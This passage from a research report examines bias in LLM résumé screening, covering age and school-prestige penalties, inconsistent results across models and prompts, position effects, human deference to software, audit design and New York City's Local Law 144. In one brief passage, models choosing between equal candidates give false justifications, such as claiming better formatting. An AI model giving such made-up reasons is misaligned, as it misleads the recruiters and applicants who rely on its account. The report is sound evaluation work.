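No published test shows at what age an LLM's penalty begins. Bone and colleagues left out ages 36 to 44 to keep their two groups distinct, but the Chinese data show the penalty growing in that range. A tester could look for the starting age by changing the graduation year one year at a time. Changing it from 2009 to 2008, for example, raises an applicant's apparent age in 2026 from 39 to 40, which would show whether a model's penalty also rises more sharply at round-number ages.

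Older applicants are unlikely to uncover such a penalty themselves. Blackham estimates that older workers in Australia pursue fewer than 0.09% of potential age discrimination complaints, and it is even harder for them to tell when software is responsible. The age discrimination claims against Workday are a rare exception.

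## School prestige

American employers may not reject an applicant for being 55, but they can usually reject one for having attended a little-known college, because no federal law protects people on the basis of the school they attended. *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, published in Contexts, notes that social class is not a protected status in American employment law either. A preference for certain schools raises a legal question mainly when it has a disparate impact by race.

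A school's name may also be evidence of an applicant's skill. Selective universities admit students with strong academic records and tend to spend more on teaching them. But admission also depends partly on family background, and some names, such as Howard University, suggest an applicant's race. The name can therefore be both evidence of skill and a proxy for something the résumé doesn't state, which makes it harder to say how a fair screener should treat it.

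### What a school's name is worth to employers

Elite degrees bring both Black and White applicants more responses from American employers, but they don't close the gap between the two groups. S. Michael Gaddis, then at the University of Michigan, ran a correspondence test of Black and White applicants with degrees from elite and less selective universities. According to the University of Michigan's *African-Americans with ‘elite’ college degrees have little advantage in job market* (2015), White applicants from elite universities could expect one response for every six résumés. Black applicants from elite universities got only about as many responses as White applicants from less selective ones.

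Employers that responded to elite graduates also advertised salaries about $2,600 higher than those that responded to other graduates. Employers that responded to Black applicants advertised salaries about $3,000 lower than those that responded to White applicants.

Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, tested schools more ordinary than Harvard. In 2014 they sent about 10,500 résumés to employers with business and health vacancies in five large American metropolitan areas. They took the work histories from real résumés and assigned the schools at random. For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, they compared selective public universities (such as University of California campuses), less selective public universities (such as California State campuses) and for-profit colleges, some of them mainly online.

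| Lower-status school compared with higher-status school | Callback rates | Callback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Less selective and selective public university, all business jobs requiring a degree | about 9% for both | about 1 |
| The same, jobs paying $65,000 or more | 5.7% and about 9.6% | about 0.59 |
| Online for-profit college and less selective public university, business jobs requiring a degree | about 7.0% and 9.1% | about 0.77 |
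| For-profit and public certificate, health jobs that don't require one | about 3.8% and 8.9% | about 0.43 |
| For-profit and public certificate, health jobs that require one | about 5.1% and 5.6% | about 0.90, could be chance |

University selectivity made no difference on average, but it helped in well-paid jobs. The advantage of attending a selective university grew by about one percentage point for every extra $10,000 of expected salary. In the worse-paid jobs, graduates of selective universities did slightly worse than others, though the difference could be due to chance.

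Deming and colleagues conclude that employers use the school as a sign of quality when they have no objective measure. Most of the health jobs that required a certificate also required a licence, which applicants could get only by passing an exam. For those jobs, the type of college made no detectable difference. Where no licence was needed, mainly in jobs for medical assistants, a for-profit certificate more than halved the callback rate. They also cite a study from Colombia, where the earnings advantage of attending a reputable college shrank after the country introduced a national exit exam whose scores employers could see.

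Some of these callbacks may reflect software settings, since Deming and colleagues note that large companies were already using applicant tracking systems to filter applicants by school.

### Class signals at law firms

Prestige can also matter for reasons that have little to do with skill. In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) studied large American law firms, where a summer post often leads to a permanent job. They applied to 316 offices with résumés that varied the applicant's gender and signalled a higher or lower social class. They also surveyed 210 lawyers and interviewed 20 who made hiring decisions.

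About 16% of the higher-class men got a callback, compared with about 6% of the lower-class women. The groups differ in gender as well as class, so the callback ratio of about 0.38 does not measure the effect of class alone. Higher class helped men but not women. The lawyers saw higher-class applicants of both sexes as a better fit with the firms' culture and clients, but they also suspected higher-class women of being less committed to a demanding career. This doubt, similar to the one about stay-at-home parents, cancelled out the women's advantage.

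The experiment tested class, not university rank, but an employer who prefers famous schools may have the same motive and would give "fit" as the reason. An LLM trained on such employers' decisions could copy the preference without evidence that school prestige predicts good work.

### Early evidence that LLMs associate good jobs with elite schools

In *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent profiles of people working at Microsoft, Meta and Google. The 432 profiles ranged from software engineers to vice presidents. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared 72.45 times per 100 profiles, compared with 8.56 times per 100 real employees on LinkedIn.

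The comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. Ranjan and Gupta counted every degree, so an invented person with two elite degrees counted twice, which is how GPT-3.5 reached 117%. The LinkedIn figure also covers all employees in these roles, most of whom are junior, while the invented profiles were split equally between junior, middle and senior posts. Among real employees, the share was 7% at the junior level, 17% at the middle level and 23% at the senior level. Weighting the levels equally gives a real share of about 15%, so the models overstated it roughly fivefold instead of eightfold. Gemini's 28% was less than twice the real share.

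These models are now obsolete, and inventing a typical employee is a different task from judging an applicant. A model might describe a typical Google engineer as a Stanford graduate and still give a top score to an engineer from Eastern Michigan University.

### Swapping the school on a real résumé

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, used a test closer to real screening. They took 400 real pairs of a job description and a résumé from 40 groups of occupations, half of them good matches. They changed the names and schools to make 80 versions of each pair, and had 12 models rate the match from 1 to 10. The schools were Ivy League universities such as Harvard, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) such as Howard, women's colleges such as Wellesley, and lesser-known ones such as Western Carolina University.

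The researchers fitted a regression to the scores, with a penalty that sets the weights of weak influences to exactly zero. They counted a model as biased in an occupation if the school's weight there was not zero. By this measure, education affected scores in more occupations than gender or race did. Later models were generally less biased, but Llama 3 showed educational bias in about 20% of occupations and its successor, Llama 3.1, in about 40%.

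The effects in the newer models were tiny, which a count of occupations doesn't show. For GPT-4o, the average effect of having attended a women's college or an HBCU instead of an Ivy League university was zero in five of the six reported groups of occupations and 0.01 points in the sixth. For Llama 3.1, the effects were at most about 0.03 points. The older models had larger effects, in both directions. Llama 1 scored HBCU graduates up to 0.46 points higher, and one version of the Yi model scored them up to 0.28 points lower.

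The results are also a poor measure of prestige. The published effects compare Ivy League graduates with graduates of HBCUs and women's colleges, but not with graduates of the lesser-known colleges, which would be the cleanest comparison. Wellesley is prestigious, and Howard signals race as well as rank, so a model that favours Howard over Harvard may be responding to either. The results show at most that school names still changed some models' scores after candidates' names had stopped doing so.

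### How much weight an LLM gives to education

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, compared the effect of education with the effects of the other characteristics in a profile. The researchers, who work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used on the platform. They built 10,800 profiles of French software developers by combining every value of each characteristic, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. The model rated the chance of hiring from 0 to 10, three times for each of the 172,800 pairs. Because the characteristics varied independently, the average difference in score between the values of a characteristic shows its effect.

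The table shows how far the score fell when one detail of a strong profile changed.

| Change to a strong profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client requires | −2.25 |
| No previous projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| One previous project and no quality badge | −0.56 |
| Wants remote work when the client requires presence | −0.5 |
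| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Past work for a small firm instead of a large one | −0.04 |

The penalty for having no record on the platform was 20 times the penalty for lacking a master's degree. Giving more weight to the record is defensible, because a freelancer's past projects, with ratings from clients, are more direct evidence of good work than a diploma. But it is hard on newcomers, who can't get a record until someone hires them. One completed project removed about half the penalty for having no record.

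Hoffmann and colleagues tested degree level and used firm size to represent employer prestige. The one model gave little weight to either, but they did not test school rank, so their results don't show that the model ignores a famous university.

The weights may also be low because the model scored profiles one at a time. When it ranked three profiles against one another, it gave more weight to education and the prestige of past employers, and less to experience and platform record. This fits the pattern in the forced-choice tests described earlier.

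### A direct test of prestige

In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B identical credentials, changing only the university, and asked for scores from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios. Six scenarios involved hiring a research scientist, and the others covered scholarships, business loans, health research grants and policy proposals.

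Comparing only MIT with the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador would not separate the effect of a university's prestige from the effect of its country. The researchers therefore used one high-prestige and one low-prestige university from a rich country, and one of each from a developing country. The table shows the average scores.

| | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT, 7.76 | Framingham State, 7.47 |
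| Latin America | National Autonomous University of Mexico, 7.53 | Guayaquil, 7.45 |

The effect of prestige is the average of the first column minus the average of the second, or about 0.19 points. The effect of country, calculated the same way from the rows, is about 0.13. In the hiring scenarios alone, prestige added 0.16 points and being in the United States added 0.19. All four effects are statistically significant. The applicants' names, which suggested English-speaking, Latino or Arabic origins, made no significant difference in a companion experiment.

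These are the best available results on prestige, but the study was small, and its hiring part used six scenarios. A university's research standing is also more relevant to a research scientist than to an accounts clerk. Dana's college could therefore matter less, or it could matter more because an accounts clerk has no publications for a model to judge.

Another of the experiments varied both the university and the journal in which the applicant had published, either *Nature* or a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Among applicants with a paper in *Nature*, those from MIT scored only 0.15 points higher than those from Guayaquil. Among those published in the little-known journal, the gap was 0.53 points. The models seemed to rely on the university more when the rest of the application was weaker, as employers did for health jobs that require no licence. Another explanation the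 researchers offer is that a paper in *Nature* has less room to raise the scores of MIT applicants, which are already close to 8.

### Comparing the sizes

The human studies report callback rates and the LLM studies report scores. Converting one into the other requires assumptions, but a rough conversion is better than treating a fraction of a point as negligible. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and applicants from lesser-known schools score d points lower on average. If the cut-off for an interview is z standard deviations above the average for the prestigious school, then

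callback ratio = (1 − Φ(z + d/s)) / (1 − Φ(z))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose that attending a prestigious school raises an applicant's score by 0.16 points, the effect in Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's hiring scenarios, and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the spread in Hoffmann and colleagues' study. An employer that interviews 10% of applicants from the prestigious school would then interview 8% of the others, a callback ratio of 0.80. If it interviewed half of the applicants from the prestigious school, the ratio would be 0.90. The penalty for a bachelor's degree, 0.06 points, would give a ratio of 0.92 at the 10% interview rate.

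These ratios fall within the range for human employers, which runs from about 1 for most business jobs to 0.59 for the best-paid ones. They don't support a closer comparison, because the spread of scores used to calculate them comes from a different task and has a large effect on the result. If the applicants are so alike that their scores vary by only half a point, the same 0.16-point penalty gives a ratio of 0.55. For GPT-4o, whose scores hardly moved when Iso and colleagues changed the school, the ratio would be close to 1 at any cut-off.

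None of the LLM studies reports a result comparable to Gaddis's on race. A tester could give an LLM Gaddis's four kinds of applicant (Black and White, from elite and less selective universities) and check whether Black applicants with elite degrees again do only about as well as White applicants without them.

### Is a preference for prestige bias?

Researchers define bias differently. Iso and colleagues call any influence of the school an implicit bias. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache argue that a model is not neutral if it scores otherwise identical candidates differently because of their universities, but they consider the effect of prestige partly justified in hiring and unjustified in business loans.

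School prestige may be informative because applicants from different schools are not really identical. In Deming and colleagues' sample, selective public universities spent $21,431 a year per student on instruction, less selective ones $5,257 and online for-profit colleges $1,258. Their graduation rates were 79%, 43% and 26%. An employer comparing two new graduates with no other evidence could reasonably expect more from the selective university's graduate. The employer doesn't need to know whether the university taught its students more or merely admitted better ones, since either would produce better workers.

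If a university's graduates do well because it admits people whose parents could pay for preparation, an employer that favors its graduates is partly rewarding the parents. An equally able applicant who chose a college close to home is judged by a group average, which is statistical discrimination even though it is legal. The lawyers who wanted colleagues to suit an elite clientele were not estimating skill, though they might have replied that pleasing clients is part of the job.

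Data on job performance could settle part of this dispute. An employer would record how well its staff work, using a measure that doesn't depend on a manager's opinion of their schools, such as errors per thousand invoices. It could then estimate

performance = a + b × rest of the résumé + c × school prestige

If c is zero, the school adds nothing to what the résumé already shows, and any weight an LLM gives it is a mistake. If c is positive, the school does help predict performance, but the LLM may still give it more weight than c justifies. None of the studies above measured performance, so we can't estimate c from them.

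Estimating c is harder than the formula suggests, because an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired. If it takes anyone from a famous university but accepts others only if they stand out in ways a résumé doesn't show, such as in an interview, those others will perform well, and c will look smaller than it is among all applicants. One remedy is to compare the people from each group who only just got hired. If those from lesser-known schools make 8 errors per thousand invoices and those from famous ones make 12, the employer has been setting a higher bar for applicants from lesser-known schools. A cleaner remedy is to hide the school from the screener for a random half of vacancies and compare how the hires from each half perform.

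The answer may also change over a career. Deming and colleagues studied new graduates partly because a school's name probably matters most to employers at that stage. If c is positive for new graduates but close to zero after ten years of work, an LLM screener could reasonably consider a 22-year-old's university but should ignore Dana's.

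## Why test results change with the model, the prompt and the human reviewer

Researchers have tested LLM screeners for race and gender bias on many more models than for bias against employment gaps or criminal records. The race and gender tests are therefore the best evidence on whether a result from one model and prompt holds for another, and often it doesn't. GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants in one study and Black applicants in another.

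### Fourteen models with the same prompt

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. In a second test, 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table gives the callback rate in the race test and the race and gender gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means that the model favoured White or male applicants. Asterisks mark gaps that remain statistically significant after allowing for the number of models tested.

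| Model | Callback rate | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
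| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one that clearly favoured White or male applicants. Seven of the 13 newer models clearly favoured Black applicants. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed almost no gap.

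The benchmark for human employers comes from Kline, Rose and Walters, who found in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give the gap as 1.6 points, which they say is adjusted for employer and occupation. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap matched the larger figure and exceeded the smaller one. The gap varied more between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, than between the 14 models, where it was about 1.1 points.

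Most of the models' gaps are small in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, advancing White applicants about 93% as often as Black applicants. Claude 3 Haiku was the exception, advancing men about 79% as often as women, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Callback rates can be less stable than the gaps between demographic groups. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the study describes the same postings and prompt for both. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. An auditor who ran only the race test would have judged the model extremely strict.

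### One model, four studies

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 give scores from 0 to 100 to about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate their altered teaching applications. Gao and colleagues and Veldanda and colleagues (2023) also tested GPT-3.5, and no two of the four studies fully agree.

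| Study | Task for GPT-3.5 | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | Say whether a résumé fits a job category | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| An and colleagues | Score an entry-level résumé from 0 to 100 | Black men 0.30 points below White men, Black women 0.38 above them | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching application from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher | Women slightly higher |
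| Gao and colleagues | Advance to a phone screen, yes or no | White applicants 2.12 points ahead | Men 1.92 points ahead |

The model version may explain some of the differences in results. Gaebler and colleagues used a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. The studies also used different jobs, documents and answer formats. Nobody appears to have run all four tests on a single version, so it is unclear which of these factors matters most.

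An and colleagues' result also shows that a small average racial gap can hide a larger penalty for Black men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. Averaging men and women equally puts Black applicants (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 = 0.038 points above White men, and White applicants 0.223 / 2 = 0.112 above them. The racial gap is therefore only 0.07 points, about a quarter of the penalty for Black men. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass, and Black men would pass 1.4 percentage points less often than White men.

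The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower. Gaebler and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they slightly favoured women and non-White applicants. Both studies found a preference for women, but their results for Black men differ.

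### What this means for the 2023 results on gaps

All the tests of LLMs on parental leave used models from 2023. The reversal on race suggests that current models may treat leave differently, but it doesn't show that the penalty has gone.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference for women and non-White applicants comes from developers' efforts to correct bias during post-training. Developers have obvious reasons to correct for race and gender, but no published evidence shows that they have done the same for employment gaps. Post-training can also make other penalties worse, as Bone and colleagues found for age in eight of ten models.

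A model's treatment of one signal also doesn't predict its treatment of another. Gao and colleagues report that models favouring Black applicants also tend to favour women, which they attribute to a common cause in training. But the correlation, about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, falls to about zero (−0.07) without GPT-3.5-turbo. Human employers show no clear pattern either. The companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues had no significant average gender gap, and according to J-PAL, applicants over forty lost only 0.6 points.

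The 2023 results are therefore evidence that an LLM can penalize a parent for taking leave, and that models released in the same year can differ widely in whether they do. They aren't an estimate for a model an employer would use in late 2026.

### Yes or no, a score or a comparison

*Can AI Judge You?* tested how the form of the answer changes what a test detects. It gave four open models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) résumés from which the researchers had removed one to three required qualifications, or to which they had added one to three preferred ones. The models answered in six formats:

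- shortlist or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two résumés, with ties allowed
- a ranking of four résumés

When researchers changed three qualifications on a résumé, the score from 0 to 100 moved in the right direction most often, followed by the 1–5 rating and then the yes/no decision. MiniMax-M3 gave a backend software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. In the yes/no format, the model shortlisted every version every time. A yes/no test could miss a penalty for an employment gap in the same way.

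A checklist can contain errors, even though it looks like the safest format because a recruiter can inspect each answer. All four models reliably spotted added qualifications, but when the researchers removed required ones, detection ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A model that overlooks a missing skill could also fail to notice a gap in a candidate's work history.

The same score can also correspond to different decisions in different models. In the study, the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes/no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that set the cut-off at 60 and then switched from MiniMax-M3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would start advancing people whom the new model would reject in a yes/no decision.

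The cut-off can change which group does better. In GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants, before Gaebler and colleagues changed any names, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants did. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly level. The sample was small and the estimates are imprecise, but any single impact ratio for this screener would have depended on the chosen cut-off.

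Models can show a stronger preference when they choose between CVs than when they score each one separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no individual model had a statistically significant preference.

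### Which résumé comes first

Position mattered more than gender in that experiment. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 did so more often than chance would explain. *Can AI Judge You?* found the opposite preference. All four models it tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it was listed second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often. When the stronger résumé was listed first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest did best when it was listed last.

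A tester can't correct for résumé order with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the bias depends on the model. Ignoring order can also produce a large false result. Suppose a tester always lists the candidate with the employment gap second, and the model ignores gaps but prefers the first résumé as often as Rozado's models did. The candidate with the gap wins 36.5% of the time and the other 63.5%, a ratio of 0.57. This false penalty is almost as large as the one Kroft and colleagues measured among American employers for eight months out of work.

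Running each pair in both orders removes the false penalty but also shrinks a real one. If a model simply takes the first résumé in a share *p* of pairs and judges the rest on their contents, then between equal candidates it chooses the first one at the rate

p + (1 − p) / 2

If the model chooses the first résumé in 63.5% of pairs, then p, the share of pairs it decides by position alone, is 27%. A 20-point penalty in the remaining pairs would show up as 0.73 × 20, or about 15 points, across all pairs. A model that always chose the first résumé would show no penalty and would look fair.

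### Recognizing the better candidate, and a tie

A screener that treats groups equally may still be bad at screening. Castleman and colleagues therefore tested separately whether a screener chooses the better candidate when one résumé has everything the other has and more, and whether it declines to choose when two candidates have the same qualifications.

For each of 186 job descriptions, the researchers had an LLM write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications, and equal versions by rewording the résumé and adding details that signalled race and gender. Models could pick the better résumé or abstain. The table covers seven of the nine models tested. The first two columns average the results on résumés written by Claude and by Gemini, and the last covers software engineering jobs.

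| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three apart | Abstained when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |

Testing a model only on picking the better candidate, or only on abstaining when candidates are equal, can be misleading. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the last column, but it abstained so readily that it missed the better candidate in about half of the close cases. Abstentions made up 94% of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem and chose a winner in 82% of the pairs that had none. When models chose between equal candidates, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as claiming that one résumé had better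 formatting when both were formatted the same way.

These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. On real résumés that people posted on Reddit, models chose the better software engineer 9 percentage points less often on average. The models were weakest when applicants differed by a single qualification, as many do in competitive jobs.

In a test of employment gaps, Llama 3.3 70B would probably show little penalty because it calls almost everything a tie. Llama 3.1 8B would often decide differently on the two résumés in a pair, but rarely because of the gap. A finding of no penalty is much more convincing if tests on the same postings have shown that the model can tell a qualified applicant from a less qualified one.

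### Rewording the prompt

On average, rewording a prompt changes little. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into another language and back, which changed, for example, "teacher" to "educator". Four such versions gave similar race and gender gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings. So did versions that left out the interview transcript, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. An and colleagues added full job postings to their short prompt, with and without an equal opportunity statement, and their results held.

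Rewording a prompt can change one model's results far more than it changes the average across models. Castleman and colleagues had a person reword their prompt without changing its meaning. Gemma 3 12B then chose the better software engineer 69% of the time, down from 96%, and declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 89% of the time, up from 37%. When an LLM reworded the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 72% of the time, down from 95%. GPT-5 chose the better candidate 94% of the time with all three wordings.

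Veldanda and colleagues ran the one test that reworded a prompt about employment gaps, and Claude's penalty fell in one field and rose in another. GPT-3.5's stable results on race are therefore weak evidence that another model would treat gaps consistently.

### Reviewers who follow the software

Employers often answer concerns about biased screeners by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protects against bias. They recruited 528 people online, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks for 16 occupations, half well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper).

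In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers dropped any task in which a participant chose him. Most participants therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The AI recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could set the bias exactly. They based the moderate bias on how three real embedding models had ranked résumés.

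The table shows the estimated chance that a participant favoured the White candidates.

| Simulated recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| About three quarters favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| About three quarters favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
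| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the software was moderately biased, the differences between participants' choices and its recommendations were small enough to be due to chance. Participants resisted only the most extreme bias, and only a little. They followed the software whether it favored or penalized a group, so a reviewer is as likely to repeat one kind of bias as the other.

Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no detectable difference to how much the software's recommendations influenced people's choices. People who called the recommendations unimportant resisted them only in some cases. Their choices moved by an average of 4% when the software favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for poorly paid ones, but by 49% when it did the opposite. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a bias more easily when it matches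 a familiar stereotype.

The experiment's only intervention was an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first shifted choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, for example towards Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the specific comparisons was. The shift also appeared in choices overall, so it doesn't show that people became better at resisting the software. The University of Washington, where the study originated, announced that bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

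The experiment may overstate how far recruiters defer to software. Participants were not mainly hiring professionals, and the four main candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation did not mean choosing a worse candidate. A recruiter who saw the software reject a plainly better candidate might object. The experiment may also understate the software's influence, because participants saw every résumé, whereas a recruiter working from a ranked list may never open the ones at the bottom.

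Wilson and colleagues removed employment dates from the résumés because people in a preliminary study had used them to judge quality, so the participants could not see any gaps. It is still untested whether reviewers would follow a model that marked down gaps, or correct it after reading that the candidate had been caring for a parent.

### Controls for a test of a gap or a record

A sound test should use the same model version, prompt, answer format and cut-off as the employer, and the tester should repeat it whenever any of these changes. To learn about LLMs in general, the tester needs several models and at least three wordings of the prompt.

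The résumés need controls too. Adding a sentence about leave or a conviction changes the text as well as the facts, and models can react to an addition as such. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés bearing names with the same résumés without any name. One Claude model scored a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none, while a Gemini model scored a weak fraud-related résumé lower with all three. A tester could therefore prepare four versions for each posting:

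- the original, with continuous work and no record
- the same résumé with the gap or the conviction
- the original with an irrelevant sentence of similar length
- the original without one required skill

The third version measures the effect of adding any text. The fourth checks that the model reacts to something that should matter, and it also provides a unit for the penalty:

relative penalty = (original − version with gap) / (original − version without the skill)

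If the original résumé scores 72, the version with the gap 66 and the version without the skill 68, the relative penalty is 6/4 = 1.5. The model deducts 1.5 times as many points for Dana's two-year gap as for not knowing the accounting software, a comparison an employer can judge more easily than "6 points out of 100". If removing the skill hardly changes the score, the ratio is meaningless, and a finding of no penalty for the gap also means little.

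The number of postings depends on how much the model's answers vary. Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same application varied by about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Taking that as the standard deviation σ, detecting a true difference d in four tests out of five requires about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

pairs. For a difference of 0.1 points, n is 392. With 400 postings, four versions, three wordings and two formats (a score and a yes/no decision), the test takes 9,600 calls. Comparing the original with the gap version side by side, in both orders and under three wordings, adds 2,400. The total of 12,000 is a quarter of what Gao and colleagues used for each model's race test.

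Tests of criminal records should also compare combinations of race and gender, because An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men that nearly disappeared in the average for all Black applicants. Testing four such groups would take 48,000 calls.

A separate experiment is needed to measure how the model's scores affect recruiters. The tester would give recruiters the same applications with the dates left in, and show the model's real scores to a randomly chosen half of the recruiters. If those recruiters reject more people with gaps than the others do, the scores are changing decisions that the employer attributes to its staff.

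## New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools. An independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial software. The law sets no passing score, and the audit does not compare applicants by age, employment gaps, criminal record or school.

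### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in an employment decision. Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can cover a tool that only helps decide who gets an interview.

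The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this definition. Under the rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment in only three cases:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the output is one of several criteria and counts for more than any other
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including a person's decision

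An employer that combines an LLM's score with a skills test and a recruiter's rating needs an audit if the LLM's score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can therefore use the same model on the same kind of applicant and only one has to comply.

An LLM that answers yes or no clearly meets the definition if nobody reads the rejected applications. One that ranks 300 applicants for a recruiter who opens only the top 20 probably does too, because the ranking alone rules out the other 280. The hardest case is an LLM that scores résumés for a recruiter who reads all of them. The employer can honestly describe the score as one factor among many, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed moderately biased recommendations almost completely. The rule doesn't specify whether to use the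 weight the employer's policy gives the score or the weight recruiters give it in practice. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review concluded that a tool is likely covered only if its output is the most significant factor or the only one.

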